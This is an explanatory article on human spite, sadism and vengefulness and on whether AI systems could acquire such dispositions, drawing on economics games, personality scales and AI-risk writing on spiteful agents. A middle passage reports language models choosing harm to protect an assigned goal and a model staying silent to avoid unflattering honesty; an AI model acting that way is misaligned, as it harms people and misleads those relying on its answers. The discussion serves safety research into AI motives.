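# Human spite, sadism and vengefulness as models for AI dispositions

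## What spite, sadism and vengefulness are, and why they are asked about in AI

Spite, sadism and vengefulness are human dispositions to harm other people. A spiteful person will accept a loss to make someone else worse off, a sadistic person enjoys another's suffering, and a vengeful person wants to harm those who seem to have done wrong. Psychologists, economists and biologists have studied all three. Some researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence now ask whether AI systems could acquire similar dispositions. They worry that a powerful system that wanted others harmed would be worse than one that merely did not care about them.

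Spite, sadism and vengefulness are easy to confuse because the same act can come from any of them. Suppose an office worker deletes the files of a project a colleague has spent months on. The deletion is spiteful if the whole team's bonus depends on the project and the worker gives up their own share just so the colleague loses hers. It is sadistic if the worker looks forward to her distress and would be disappointed if she didn't mind. It is vengeful if the worker wants revenge because she took credit for the worker's idea last year. But the worker may have none of these motives. Deleting the files because the shared drive was full, without caring whose they were, would be callous. The deletion would be strategic if the two were competing for a promotion and the worker would have been just as content had she withdrawn her application.

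The colleague suffers the same loss in each case, but something different would have stopped the worker each time: a bigger storage drive, a rival's withdrawal, or learning that somebody else had taken the credit.

*Sabotage in the workplace* (Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke, 2002) found that sabotage at work most often follows an injustice. Saboteurs were more likely to want retaliation after bad personal treatment, and more likely to want to restore the balance after an unfair distribution of rewards. *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations* (Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues, 2019) analysed 139 Dutch people's accounts of a time they had taken revenge. Sabotage, which was coded to include trying to get someone fired and withholding information, made up 10 of the 172 acts of revenge and 17 of the 174 offences that people were avenging, so even in this small sample the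 type of act is a poor guide to the motive.

### How researchers define the three

Most fields that study spite count an act as spiteful only if it also leaves the person who does it worse off. Evolutionary biologists reserve the word for behaviour that harms both parties, and economists for giving up money to reduce someone else's. An example is choosing to receive $4 while another person gets $1 when both could have received $5. *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014), which presents a questionnaire called the Spitefulness Scale, uses this narrow meaning to separate spite from selfishness, sadism and ordinary aggression, which need not hurt the person who acts.

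To count as spite, an act must also bring the actor no later benefit, which is hard to establish. Biologists rarely find clear examples of spite in animals, partly because they can seldom rule out such a benefit, as *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* explains. Some researchers don't require the actor to lose anything. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no loss to themselves and counted the harm as spite.

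*Sadism*, a research review by Foulkes (2019), defines sadism as a tendency to enjoy other people's physical or psychological suffering. The milder form found in the general population is called everyday sadism. Some psychologists would also count people who are cruel for the sake of power as sadists. Foulkes leaves that motive out, partly because enjoyment may be the reason people want power over others. Sadism doesn't require a grievance or any sacrifice by the sadist, but it can occur together with spite. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes an experiment in which, among people high in one of the "dark" personality traits, only the sadists would put in extra time and effort to blast an innocent opponent with noise.

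Vengefulness requires a grievance, real or perceived. Its target can be someone other than the offender. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, includes "displaced" revenge on uninvolved third parties. Vengefulness also differs from retributivism, the moral view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not punishing them does any good. A judge can hold that view without personally wanting to hurt the defendant.

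Scholars disagree about whether revenge has a purpose beyond the harm it does. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013), quote several definitions on which it has none. The social theorist Jon Elster defines revenge as imposing suffering on people because they made the avenger suffer. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke calls it "personal and non-instrumental". McCullough and his co-authors object that such definitions don't explain why revenge exists. They instead define it by its function, as the product of a mental system that responds to harm and that evolved because it deterred further harm.

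These two kinds of definition are compatible. An avenger may want the offender to suffer without thinking about the future, even if the capacity for this desire spread among our ancestors because it deterred attackers. Deterrence would then explain why the motive exists without being part of it.

| | Must the actor pay a cost? | Must the victim suffer? | Must there be pleasure? | Must there be a grievance? |
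|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Yes, on the narrow definition | No; being worse off is enough | No | No, though anger often sets it off |
| Sadism | No, though some sadists will pay | Yes | Yes, on the usual definition | No |
| Vengefulness | No, though revenge often carries a risk | Disputed; some definitions require only a loss | No, though it may follow | Yes, real or imagined |

### Acts, dispositions and preferences

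Deleting the files is a single act, whereas a disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whatever produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives solubility in water as a fairly clear example, where the condition is being put into water and the result is dissolving. A sugar lump is soluble even while it is dry, and a person can likewise be vengeful for years without harming anyone, because nobody has wronged them or they have had no chance to retaliate.

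Saying that someone prefers an outcome goes further than describing a disposition, because it is a claim about what the behaviour is for. A mousetrap has a disposition to snap but no preferences. People infer preferences from several kinds of evidence at once, since a person with a desire tends to act, feel and think in characteristic ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of desire. A chatbot that reliably answers insults with insults has a disposition to retaliate, but it takes more evidence to show that it wants the user to be worse off.

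A preference is intrinsic if its object is wanted for itself, and instrumental if its object is wanted as a means to something else. In *Human Aggression*, Anderson and Bushman (2002) make the same distinction between an aggressor's ultimate and immediate goals. A robber and someone who commits an assault both intend harm when they act, but the robber's ultimate goal is usually money, while the other's is usually the harm itself. Motives can also be mixed, and an angry attack may be partly calculated, for example to discourage the next provocation.

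Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, applies this distinction to cruelty. Spectators' pleasure at a bullfight could come from sadism, but it could equally come from enjoying an impressive spectacle while lacking empathy for the bull. Buhler therefore defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some contexts, and doesn't require pleasure. Under this definition, a person who wants an enemy to suffer and finds the suffering fair rather than enjoyable is a sadist. The definition is easier to apply to machines because one can ask what a system pursues without first settling whether it feels anything. However, it blurs the boundary between sadism and vengefulness, which the psychologists' definition keeps.

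Much of the harmful behaviour that researchers provoke in AI systems is instrumental by design. For example, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) pairs goals with harms so that a model can keep its assigned goal only by doing the harm. It presents these conflicts in forms that range from a few lines of text to a simulated inbox. If a model chooses the harm, researchers learn what it will do to protect a goal. To find spite, they would have to make the goal safe and see whether the model did the harm anyway.

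### The 2023 definition

The most developed account of spite in AI comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI might lead to conflict and suffering on a very large scale. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. Their three examples are generalized spite, directed at other agents as such; vengeful spite, directed at agents that seem to have wronged the spiteful agent or broken a norm; and group-specific spite, directed at members of a particular group. They observe that in humans, an unconditional wish to seriously harm others is rare, hostility to outgroups is more widespread, and a wish to punish some kinds of wrongdoing is found everywhere.

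This definition is wider than the psychologists' because it doesn't require the agent to lose or risk anything. If the office worker could delete the files at no risk, and did so only to ruin the colleague's work, the motive would be spiteful by Macé and colleagues' definition but not by Marcus and colleagues'. The wider definition also covers vengefulness, which psychologists treat as a separate trait, and many cases of sadism, since victims generally prefer not to suffer. It doesn't require suffering, though, because an agent could frustrate someone's wishes without that person ever finding out.

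The narrow definition counts harm as spite only if the one who causes it also loses something. There is a good reason to drop this requirement for AI, because a very powerful system might be able to harm people while losing almost nothing, and the narrow definition would miss that case, which matters most. But the requirement is useful in research on people. When someone pays to hurt a stranger and gains nothing by it, most selfish explanations don't fit. Without that evidence, researchers have to establish the motive in some other way, and Macé and colleagues list good tests for spite among the problems still to be solved. Where the two meanings might be confused, it helps to use "spite" only for harm that also leaves the one who causes it worse off, and "spiteful preference" for the wider notion.

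### Why a spiteful AI might be worse than an indifferent one

Macé and colleagues give two reasons for concern. The first is that spite makes an agent more willing to risk destructive conflict. They assume that such conflicts arise when agents bargain without knowing how much the other side will concede, and so must weigh the chance of a better deal against the risk of a fight. A spiteful agent minds the fight less because the other side loses too, and values winning more because the other side ends up with less.

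An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Two agents can split 100 units of some resource evenly, but one considers demanding 70. If the other gives in, the split is 70 to 30. If the other refuses, they fight, which destroys 40 units and leaves each with 30. An agent that cares only about its own share gains 20 if the demand succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, so it should make the demand only if the chance of success is above one half.

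Now suppose the agent values each outcome at its own share minus half of the other's. The even split is worth 50 − 25 = 25 to it, a successful demand is worth 70 − 15 = 55, and a fight is worth 30 − 15 = 15. Compared with the even split, the agent gains 30 if the demand succeeds and loses only 10 if it fails, so it should make the demand whenever the chance of success is above one quarter.

The argument has limits, which Macé and colleagues partly acknowledge. Spite does not necessarily raise the expected harm from conflict, since an opponent who knows about it may back down sooner. Conflict also matters most if at least one of the AI systems is reasonably well aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its developers or users intend, because otherwise the systems would ignore human interests whether or not they fought. Spite could also do harm less directly, by making aligned systems less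 willing to form alliances against misaligned ones.

Their other reason is that spite can make harm a goal. An indifferent system harms people when they are in its way, and has no reason to continue once it has achieved its goal. A system with a spiteful preference has a reason to continue even then, and might create suffering that serves no further purpose.

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect them to last, since an agent will generally try to keep the preferences it has. If so, a developer who failed to give a system the right goals might still keep out this especially bad one, though they are not confident that this is possible. They argue from bargaining theory and comparisons with humans, not from any AI system known to have such a motive, but they suggest four ways training might produce one.

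### How a language model gets its dispositions

Today these systems are mostly language models. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of mostly human text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. To predict this text well, the model has to learn a lot about how people behave, including cruel and vengeful people, and at this stage it can continue a revenge tragedy as readily as a recipe. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples, often of a helpful assistant answering questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks. A person, another model or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes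 higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers choose the text, examples and scores used in training, but they do not choose each disposition individually, and training can produce some that nobody seems to have chosen. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, and that not all of these look like the result of deliberate training or commercial interest. One model avoided saying anything when an honest reply would have been unflattering. That is very different from wanting to hurt anyone, but it does mean that if a developer didn't plan for a model to be spiteful, this is only weak evidence that it isn't.

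A language model has learned from a vast record of human spite, cruelty and revenge, but it has had no childhood and no ancestors who survived by frightening off attackers. It is therefore unclear which of the human constructs, if any, describe something real in such a system, and which depend on feelings or a history that it may not have. It is also unclear whether psychologists' questionnaires, laboratory games and studies of child development can help the people who test and train these models.

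## Spite: paying a cost to make someone else worse off

The narrow definition of spite covers a wide range of behaviour because the actor's loss can be of any size. It includes divorcing couples who wreck the value of the things they are dividing. It also includes a driver who takes a long time to leave a parking space because someone is waiting for it, an example from the Spitefulness Scale of Marcus and colleagues. People who accept a loss to punish a cheat meet the definition too, though few of us would call them spiteful in everyday speech. The definition excludes locals who mislead tourists and lose nothing by it, which Kimbrough and Reiss give as an example of spite in the wide sense.

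Kimbrough and Reiss dropped the cost because it makes spite harder to measure. If harming someone costs money, a person who refrains may not want to do harm, or may want to but think the price too high. Removing the price should show who wants to do harm. But when harm is free, people may also do it out of boredom or carelessness, or because an experiment gives them nothing else to do.

### A simple model of spite

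Economists often describe a person's attitude to someone else's money with a single number. In the simplest version, the person judges an outcome by

U = own payoff + *a* × other's payoff

where U is how good the outcome is for that person and *a* is the weight they put on the other's payoff. Someone with an *a* of zero is selfish, and someone with a positive *a* is altruistic. A negative *a* is a spiteful preference in the wide sense. The bargainer in the earlier example who subtracted half of the opponent's share had an *a* of −0.5.

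In the earlier choice between $5 each and $4 for oneself with $1 for the other, the even split is worth 5 + 5*a* and the uneven one is worth 4 + *a*. The uneven split is better only if *a* is below −0.25. Anyone who chooses it gives up $1 to make the other person lose $4, and must therefore be willing to pay more than 25 cents for each dollar of harm.

A person who can pay *c* to make someone else lose *h* will do it if *a* is below −*c*/*h*. When harm is free, any negative *a* is enough. The wide definition therefore includes everyone with a spiteful preference, while the narrow one includes only people whose preference is strong enough for the price they face.

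Unlike a spiteful person, an envious person minds the other's money only when the other has more. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt model envy by subtracting from the person's own payoff α times the amount by which the other is ahead. Suppose someone can have either $10 while the other gets $3, or $9 while the other gets nothing. An envious person takes the $10, because the other has less either way. A spiteful person takes the $9 if *a* is below −1/3.

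The table shows what four kinds of people would choose, with their own payoff given first.

| | $5 and $5, or $4 and $1 | $10 and $3, or $9 and $0 | $5 and $9, or $4 and $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (*a* = 0) | $5 and $5 | $10 and $3 | $5 and $9 |
| Envious (α = 1) | $5 and $5 | $10 and $3 | $4 and $4 |
| Spiteful (*a* = −0.5) | $4 and $1 | $9 and $0 | $4 and $4 |
| Competitive (*a* = −1) | $4 and $1 | $9 and $0 | $4 and $4 |

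The competitive player cares only about the size of their lead, so they maximise their own payoff minus the other player's. This is the same formula with *a* set to −1. Taking $9 instead of $10 widens the lead from $7 to $9, so the competitive player makes the same choice as the spiteful one without bearing the other player any ill will. Some game theorists define spite as maximising this difference. To separate the motives, an experimenter would have to change what the player is competing for, for example by comparing their score with a third person's. Only a spiteful player would then have a reason to harm the original opponent.

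Some situations hide spite altogether. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, analysed a market in which nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. A buyer who bids *x* and wins keeps 10 − *x*, and the seller gets *x*. If the buyer loses, other people share the whole $10. With a probability *p* of winning, the buyer's utility is

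*p*[(10 − *x*) + *ax*] + (1 − *p*)10*a* = 10*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*(10 − *x*)

As long as the buyer cares more about their own money than about other people's, 1 − *a* is positive, and the best bid is the one that maximizes *p*(10 − *x*). That bid doesn't depend on *a*, so spiteful, selfish and altruistic buyers can all bid the same amount, and we can't tell from their bids which of them is spiteful.

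### Why people turn down money

Much of the evidence on costly spite comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and otherwise neither gets anything. A selfish responder would take any positive offer, but people often refuse low ones.

Refusing $2 out of $20 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $18, so an *a* just below −1/9 is enough to explain the refusal. Envy explains it equally well. A responder with an *a* of −0.5 refuses any offer below a third of the money, and so does an envious responder with an α of 1, so we can't distinguish spite from envy by looking at refusals in this game.

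The words economists use make this harder to see. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, built a model in which people refuse positive offers if and only if they have some degree of spite. But "spite" in their model means disliking being behind, which other economists call envy. From earlier experimental data, they also predicted that two kinds of people would refuse. When dividing money with someone who has no say, one kind gives nothing away and the other gives away a substantial share. It would be odd to call the generous kind spiteful in the ordinary sense.

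Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, proposed that a low offer wounds responders' pride, and that they see it as unfair, get angry and act out of spite. In their experiment, people received an offer of $1 or $2. Some knew that the proposer was dividing $20 and others didn't. Some had a fallback, an amount they would receive if they refused, and the experimenters varied whether responders believed the proposer knew about it. Responders were angriest, and refused most often, when they knew how uneven the split was and thought the proposer knew their fallback. In that situation, more than a third turned down $2 for a fallback of $1, giving up $1 to take $18 away from the proposer. That choice requires an *a* of only about −0.06.

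Anger predicted the refusals better than judgments of unfairness did. This suggests that responders have to take an offer personally, as well as see it as unfair, before they refuse it. *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* (Rotemberg, 2006) cites two other findings that support this. Responders react differently to the same offer if a computer picked it at random. And when a refusal triggered a payment to a third person, people refused about as often as before, even though refusing could now increase inequality. Neither result would be expected if people simply disliked unequal payoffs.

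There is also evidence against anger as the cause. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, recorded responders' brain and facial muscle activity in the ultimatum game and in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. People reported more anger in the impunity game but refused far less often. They frowned at unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict refusal. Buskens and colleagues conclude that responders want to retaliate against the proposer and restore equity, and refuse only when refusing achieves that. This result doesn't rule out spite, because a spiteful responder would also have no reason to refuse when the proposer loses nothing.

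No value of *a* can explain a refusal in the impunity game, because refusing lowers the responder's payoff and leaves the proposer's unchanged. Yet *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* found that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in that game, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary one. Responders refused about as often when the proposer would never find out. If those figures are typical, as many as half of the people who refuse an unfair offer might do so even if it hurt only themselves. A refused offer is therefore weak evidence of spite unless the experiment also tests whether the harm to the proposer affected the decision.

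### How many people are spiteful?

Levine used the ultimatum game to estimate how spite varies across a population. He took the last of ten rounds from experiments that other researchers ran in four countries, and scaled the amount being divided to $10. Of the proposers, 28% asked to keep about $5, 52% about $6, and 20% about $7 or more. Responders accepted every demand for about $5, 82% of those for $6, and 65% of those for $7. Levine treated the three groups of proposers as three types of people and assumed that responders came in the same proportions. He therefore took the 20% of proposers who demanded the most to be the same type as the roughly 20% of responders who refused a $6 demand, and called this type spiteful.

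The simple formula did not fit the data. To explain why only some people of the middle type refused a $7 demand, Levine had to assume that they were undecided about it. That means 3 + 7*a* = 0, which makes *a* about −0.43. But people that spiteful would do better to demand $7 themselves, and the middle group demanded $6. Levine solved this by making the weight depend on the other person:

weight = (*a* + λ*b*) / (1 + λ)

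Here *b* is what the player believes the other person's *a* to be, and λ is how much that belief matters. Levine settled on a λ of 0.45, with an *a* of −0.9 for the spiteful type and −0.22 for the middle type. He used a second game to set the altruistic type's *a* at 0.29. On these figures, someone of the middle type would pay 43 cents to make a spiteful person lose a dollar, but only 6 cents to make an altruist lose one.

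Marcus and colleagues cite Levine for the claim that 20% of players are spiteful. That figure is the share of one type in a fitted model, not a count of people who did something spiteful. The middle type also has a negative *a*, so on the wide definition 72% of people in the model are spiteful.

Rotemberg thinks Levine's estimate of how many people are spiteful is far too high. By Levine's formula, 72% of people would pay at least 22 cents to make an average stranger lose a dollar, and 20% would pay 69 cents or more. (Rotemberg gives even higher figures, over 25 and over 95 cents.) We would expect people this spiteful to commit vandalism on a massive scale. Rotemberg also points to experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which 73% of people gave up 100 units of money so that someone else could gain 400. None of Levine's three types would do that. Rotemberg instead proposes that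 most people are mildly altruistic until someone shows them too little consideration, and then they get angry and enjoy hurting that person.

A later experiment supports Rotemberg. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, 346 people could spend points to raise or lower an anonymous player's score, which changed by three for each point spent. Lowering the score makes sense only if the weight is below −1/3, and raising it only if the weight is above 1/3. Levine's figures imply that about 20% would lower the score and nobody would raise it, but 8% lowered it and 66% raised it. The 8% may be too high. Of the 16 spiteful participants who answered a question about what they had done, only 9 correctly reported lowering the score, so some may have been confused or embarrassed. The game may also have encouraged kindness, since the instructions called the other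 player a "partner" throughout.

People who refuse low offers are responding to someone who treated them badly, whereas the participants in this experiment had no reason to dislike their partner. That probably explains much of the difference between the 8% here and the third or more who turned down $2 in Pillutla and Murnighan's experiment. The price also matters, because Pillutla and Murnighan's responders destroyed $18 for each dollar they gave up.

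### Destroying money for nothing

The joy-of-destruction game also removes the provocation. In a typical version, two anonymous players each have some money and can pay to destroy part of the other's, which nobody then receives. In *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, 10% of 172 participants paid to destroy their partner's money, close to the one in nine that an earlier study had found. A good or bad mood made no significant difference. Participants expected more than twice as much destruction as there was, so some of those who destroyed money may have done so because they expected their partner to destroy theirs.

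Other experiments have produced rates of up to about 40%. *Investigating the effects of social information* gives two reasons why some of these rates may be too high. In some of the games, destroying money cost nothing. In many of them, players could only destroy money or do nothing, so some may have destroyed it because that was the only interesting thing to do.

Kimbrough and Reiss dealt with part of this problem by hiding the chance to do harm inside an ordinary task. Their 48 students each took part in 16 auctions in which the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. A losing bidder could therefore make the winner pay more by bidding higher. Before the final bids, the experimenters announced the highest bid so far, so a student could bid just below it without risking an accidental win. Students who lost could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price. The winner could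 not tell whether someone had pushed up the price out of spite.

Of the 45 students who had the opportunity to do harm, 5 did as much as they could every time, another 8 did so at least half of the time, and 6 never did any. The first two groups together make up 13 students, or 29%. Marcus and colleagues describe roughly 25% of the students as consistently spiteful, but Kimbrough and Reiss don't give that figure. Kimbrough and Reiss report that 73% of the students kept to a steady level of harm, whether high or low, and that most of the others became more spiteful over time.

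Nearly 70% of the decisions were either completely harmless or as harmful as possible. The simple model implies this when harm is free, because anyone with a negative *a* should do as much of it as they can. A student who didn't care about the winner could also have raised a bid, since it cost nothing. But Kimbrough and Reiss argue that indifferent students would have spread their bids evenly over the harmless and harmful amounts, and the actual bids weren't spread that way. The experiment is good evidence that some people repeatedly harm strangers when it is free and nobody can find out, but it can't show how many of them would have paid to do it.

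Mill and Morgan studied whether people are more destructive towards political opponents. For *The Cost of a Divided America* (Mill and Morgan, 2020), they recruited 2,616 Americans who had voted, or planned to vote, for Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton in 2016. Each participant made three decisions about points for themselves and another voter:

- They kept 70 points whatever they did, and could cut the other's 100 points to as few as 85.
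- They kept 100 points whatever they did, and could again cut the other's 100 to as few as 85.
- They could give up as many as 20 of their own 70 points to cut the other's 100 by up to 30.

Envy could explain harm by a participant with 70 points, who starts out behind, but not by one with 100, who is never behind. A participant has to give something up to do harm only in the last decision, where taking the full 30 points requires an *a* below −2/3.

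Participants destroyed some of the other person's points 47% of the time if that person had voted for the opposing candidate, and 40% of the time if they had voted for the same one. The difference came from Clinton voters, while Trump voters treated the two groups about equally. Among participants who destroyed any points, the amount hardly depended on how the other person had voted. Political hostility added some destruction, but most of it would apparently have happened anyway, so there was more of what Macé and colleagues call generalized spite than group-specific spite.

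Each point was worth only a fifth of a cent. Mill and Morgan deliberately kept the stakes low so that spite would be easy to detect, which makes the 40% figure a poor guide to how people behave when the harm is serious. Still, in an earlier experiment, students who made the same decisions for payoffs of up to €6 behaved similarly.

### The Spitefulness Scale

Games like these measure what people do in one artificial situation. Marcus and colleagues wanted to measure spitefulness as a lasting trait, but in 2014 no questionnaire for it existed. They wrote 31 statements about situations in which the respondent would harm someone else and also lose something, if only a little time. They asked 946 students at two American universities, and then 297 American adults recruited online, to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

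Marcus and colleagues used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate tendencies lie behind a set of answers, and found evidence of one main tendency. The strongest factor was almost four times as large as the next. They then kept the 17 statements that best separated more spiteful people from less spiteful ones. One describes taking a punch so that a disliked person gets two, which in the simple model requires an *a* below −0.5 for that person. Others describe accepting extra work so that a disliked colleague has to do some too, and making one's front yard uglier after a neighbour complains about it.

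Ten of the original statements described a lack of spite, such as being happy with a raise even if colleagues got bigger ones, but the selection kept only two of them. People who tend to agree with any statement will therefore score as more spiteful than they are. In six of the 17 selected statements, the victim is someone the respondent dislikes, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean hostility to people in general.

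People who scored higher on spite reported more aggression, with correlations of 0.52 among the students and 0.58 among the adults, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were less prone to guilt (−0.51 and −0.48) and had somewhat lower self-esteem. Men scored higher than women, and younger adults higher than older ones. More spiteful people also scored higher on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which bears on whether the dark traits have a common core.

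The highest correlations, 0.65 and 0.71, were with callousness. This is awkward for a test of spite, because callousness is indifference to what happens to others, and a spiteful person cares enough to accept a cost to harm them. A correlation of 0.71 means the two measures share about half their variation. Marcus and colleagues regard the traits as related but distinct. Since all their data were self-reports, they could not check whether high scorers would accept a cost to hurt someone.

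Later studies tested whether scores on a spite scale predict spiteful behavior. In Gordon and Birney (2024), *Self-reported spite predicts spiteful behavior in an online crowd-sourced sample*, 113 people in the UK played a joy-of-destruction game and then filled in the scale. People with higher scores were more likely to spend something on destroying the other player's resources, and among those who did, higher scorers spent more. Mill and Morgan also found that participants who scored higher on a spite questionnaire destroyed more. *Prioritizing Harm* found a link between scores and spiteful choices in a game among 120 psychiatric inpatients with psychotic disorders. The result is unlikely to be a fluke because it appeared in such different groups, but the games were all artificial and Gordon and Birney's sample was small.

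*A behavioral measure for spite* (2026) adapted a psychology task on generosity, in which people choose how much to give up for others who are more or less close to them. In the new version, participants could accept a smaller reward to make someone they disliked lose money. More than half did so at least once in the first experiment. They did it less often as the social distance to the disliked person grew, with the rate falling steeply at first and then more gradually. In the second experiment, spiteful choices correlated with higher scores on the Spitefulness Scale.

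Spite may have been so common partly because the rewards were hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing real, and partly because they were thinking of people they disliked. Under the simple model, people should choose spite more often when the victim loses more and they give up the same amount themselves. They didn't in the first experiment, and the effect was weak in the second, which had older participants. Perhaps people who want to spite someone care more about doing some harm than about how much they do.

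It's also uncertain whether the scale measures a lasting trait. PsyPost's *new research highlights spite as a motivator of conspiracy theory beliefs* describes a study that used the scale to examine belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers called for further work on whether it captures a stable trait or a temporary state. Kimbrough and Reiss found that most of their students behaved consistently, which suggests that some people are reliably more spiteful than others, but they watched the students for only an hour.

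### Is it spite to punish the selfish?

Spite is also linked to punishing selfish people, which many would approve of. In *Individual differences in spite predict costly third-party punishment*, Martínez and Maner ran four studies in which participants could pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards another person. More spiteful participants punished more, even after controlling for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A desire for retribution statistically explained the link.

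This is spite on the narrow definition, provided that the punisher gets nothing back later. Some researchers would object that punishment is different because its purpose is to change how people behave. *Investigating the effects of social information* makes this distinction, treating harm as a means in punishment and as the end in spite. But by that criterion, Martínez and Maner's punishers were also spiteful, to the extent that they wanted retribution rather than better behaviour. They were vengeful too, since their target had done something wrong, so the same act can be both spiteful and vengeful. Such spite can have good effects, because selfish people who expect it have a reason to behave better.

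The simple model doesn't easily explain why these punishers single out the selfish. Someone with a fixed negative *a* would harm selfish and generous people alike when the price and the damage were the same. The weight has to depend on how the other person has behaved, much as it does in Levine's model.

Part of the link with retribution may come from the questionnaire itself. Two of the 17 statements in the Spitefulness Scale are about accepting some harm or suffering so that others get the punishment they deserve. People who want wrongdoers to suffer will agree with both and score as more spiteful, even if they would never harm anyone but wrongdoers. Researchers could test this by checking whether the other 15 statements still predict punishment on their own.

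In one of the four studies, spiteful participants also paid more to punish people who had been generous. A desire to threaten the person explained this link, since punishing generosity can't be retribution for selfishness. Most people would find this more malicious than punishing the selfish, but it may be less spiteful in the strict sense, because someone who threatens another person often hopes to gain from it.

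## Sadism: taking pleasure in another's suffering

Unlike a spiteful person, who gives something up to hurt someone, a sadist gets pleasure from it. Until recently, most research on sadism was about criminals, especially sex offenders, but psychologists now also study everyday sadism in the general population. According to the research review *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, around 7% of students report everyday sadism, and the true figure may be higher because people don't like to admit it.

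### What sadism is not

Lasko (2021), in *Articulating the Heart of Darkness*, distinguishes psychopathy from sadism by separating callousness from enjoyment. People high in psychopathy may hurt others for money or status and be indifferent to the pain, whereas for a sadist, hurting someone is itself the reward. This difference matters for treatment because many programmes for offenders try to make them understand what their victims went through. Foulkes, in *Sadism*, warns that this may only draw a sadist's attention to the suffering they enjoy.

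Sadists are usually callous, since it would be hard to enjoy someone's distress while sharing it. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* treats callousness as a requirement for sadism. But many callous people get no pleasure from others' suffering.

Schadenfreude is pleasure at another person's misfortune when one didn't directly cause it. Researchers disagree about how it relates to sadism. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* holds that sadism differs because it includes actively harming people, whereas Ward (2025), in *Cruelty in the Everyday*, counts schadenfreude as a form of everyday sadism. Many psychologists also recognise "vicarious" sadism, the enjoyment of pain that somebody else inflicted, so who caused the harm can't fully separate the two. It may help to ask whether someone enjoys the suffering itself. A voter who is delighted that a politician lost an election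 would probably be just as delighted to hear that the politician felt relieved, but a sadist would not be.

Sexual sadism is arousal at another person's pain or humiliation. Outside prisons and clinics, people mostly act on it with consenting partners. Foulkes cites a survey of 1,040 adults in which 5.5% had engaged in sadistic sexual behaviour at least once, and another of 367 men aged 40 to 79 in which 21.8% had fantasised about causing pain. Older studies found that people who practise sexual sadism consensually tend not to be cruel in the rest of their lives. Someone who stops as soon as their partner wants to is not trying to make the partner worse off. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual treats sexual sadism as a disorder only if it distresses the person, disrupts their life or leads them to harm someone who hasn't consented.

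### Asking people whether they are sadists

Researchers usually measure everyday sadism with questionnaires. *The Psychometric Properties and Utility of the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale* (O'Meara, Davies and Hammond, 2011) presented one with ten statements. Plouffe, Saklofske and Smith, in *The Assessment of Sadistic Personality*, started with 20 statements, which they later cut to nine. The table gives examples from these and two other scales, including statements that a person might agree with for reasons other than sadism.

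| Scale | A typical statement | A more doubtful one | Another reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Sadistic Impulse Scale | "Hurting people is exciting" | "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people" | Bad temper |
| Assessment of Sadistic Personality | "Being mean to others can be exciting" | "I think about hurting people who irritate me" | Anger or a wish for revenge |
| Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies | "I enjoy physically hurting people" | "In video games, I like the realistic blood spurts" | A taste for good graphics |
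| Short Dark Tetrad (sadism part) | "Watching a fist-fight excites me" | "I know how to hurt someone with words alone" | It is true of nearly everyone |

The scales also rest on different ideas of what sadism is. The Assessment of Sadistic Personality includes statements about dominating people, such as "I never get tired of pushing people around", because its developers count cruelty for the sake of power as sadism. It also includes statements about lacking empathy, which Foulkes thinks belong in a test of psychopathy. Its developers later dropped one of the nine statements, about not purposely hurting even people one dislikes, because the answers barely distinguished more sadistic from less sadistic people. Plouffe, Kowalski and colleagues (2023), in *The Revised Assessment of Sadistic Personality (ASP-8)*, tested the remaining eight on Russian, Greek, Serbian and British adults, with mostly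 good results.

Lasko gave three of these questionnaires to about 500 students and ran a factor analysis on the answers. She expected three separate tendencies and found four. Three of the four were verbal cruelty, vicarious sadism and, roughly, physical cruelty. The fourth was harder to interpret, but it might reflect contempt for other people or a habit of hurting them to improve one's own mood.

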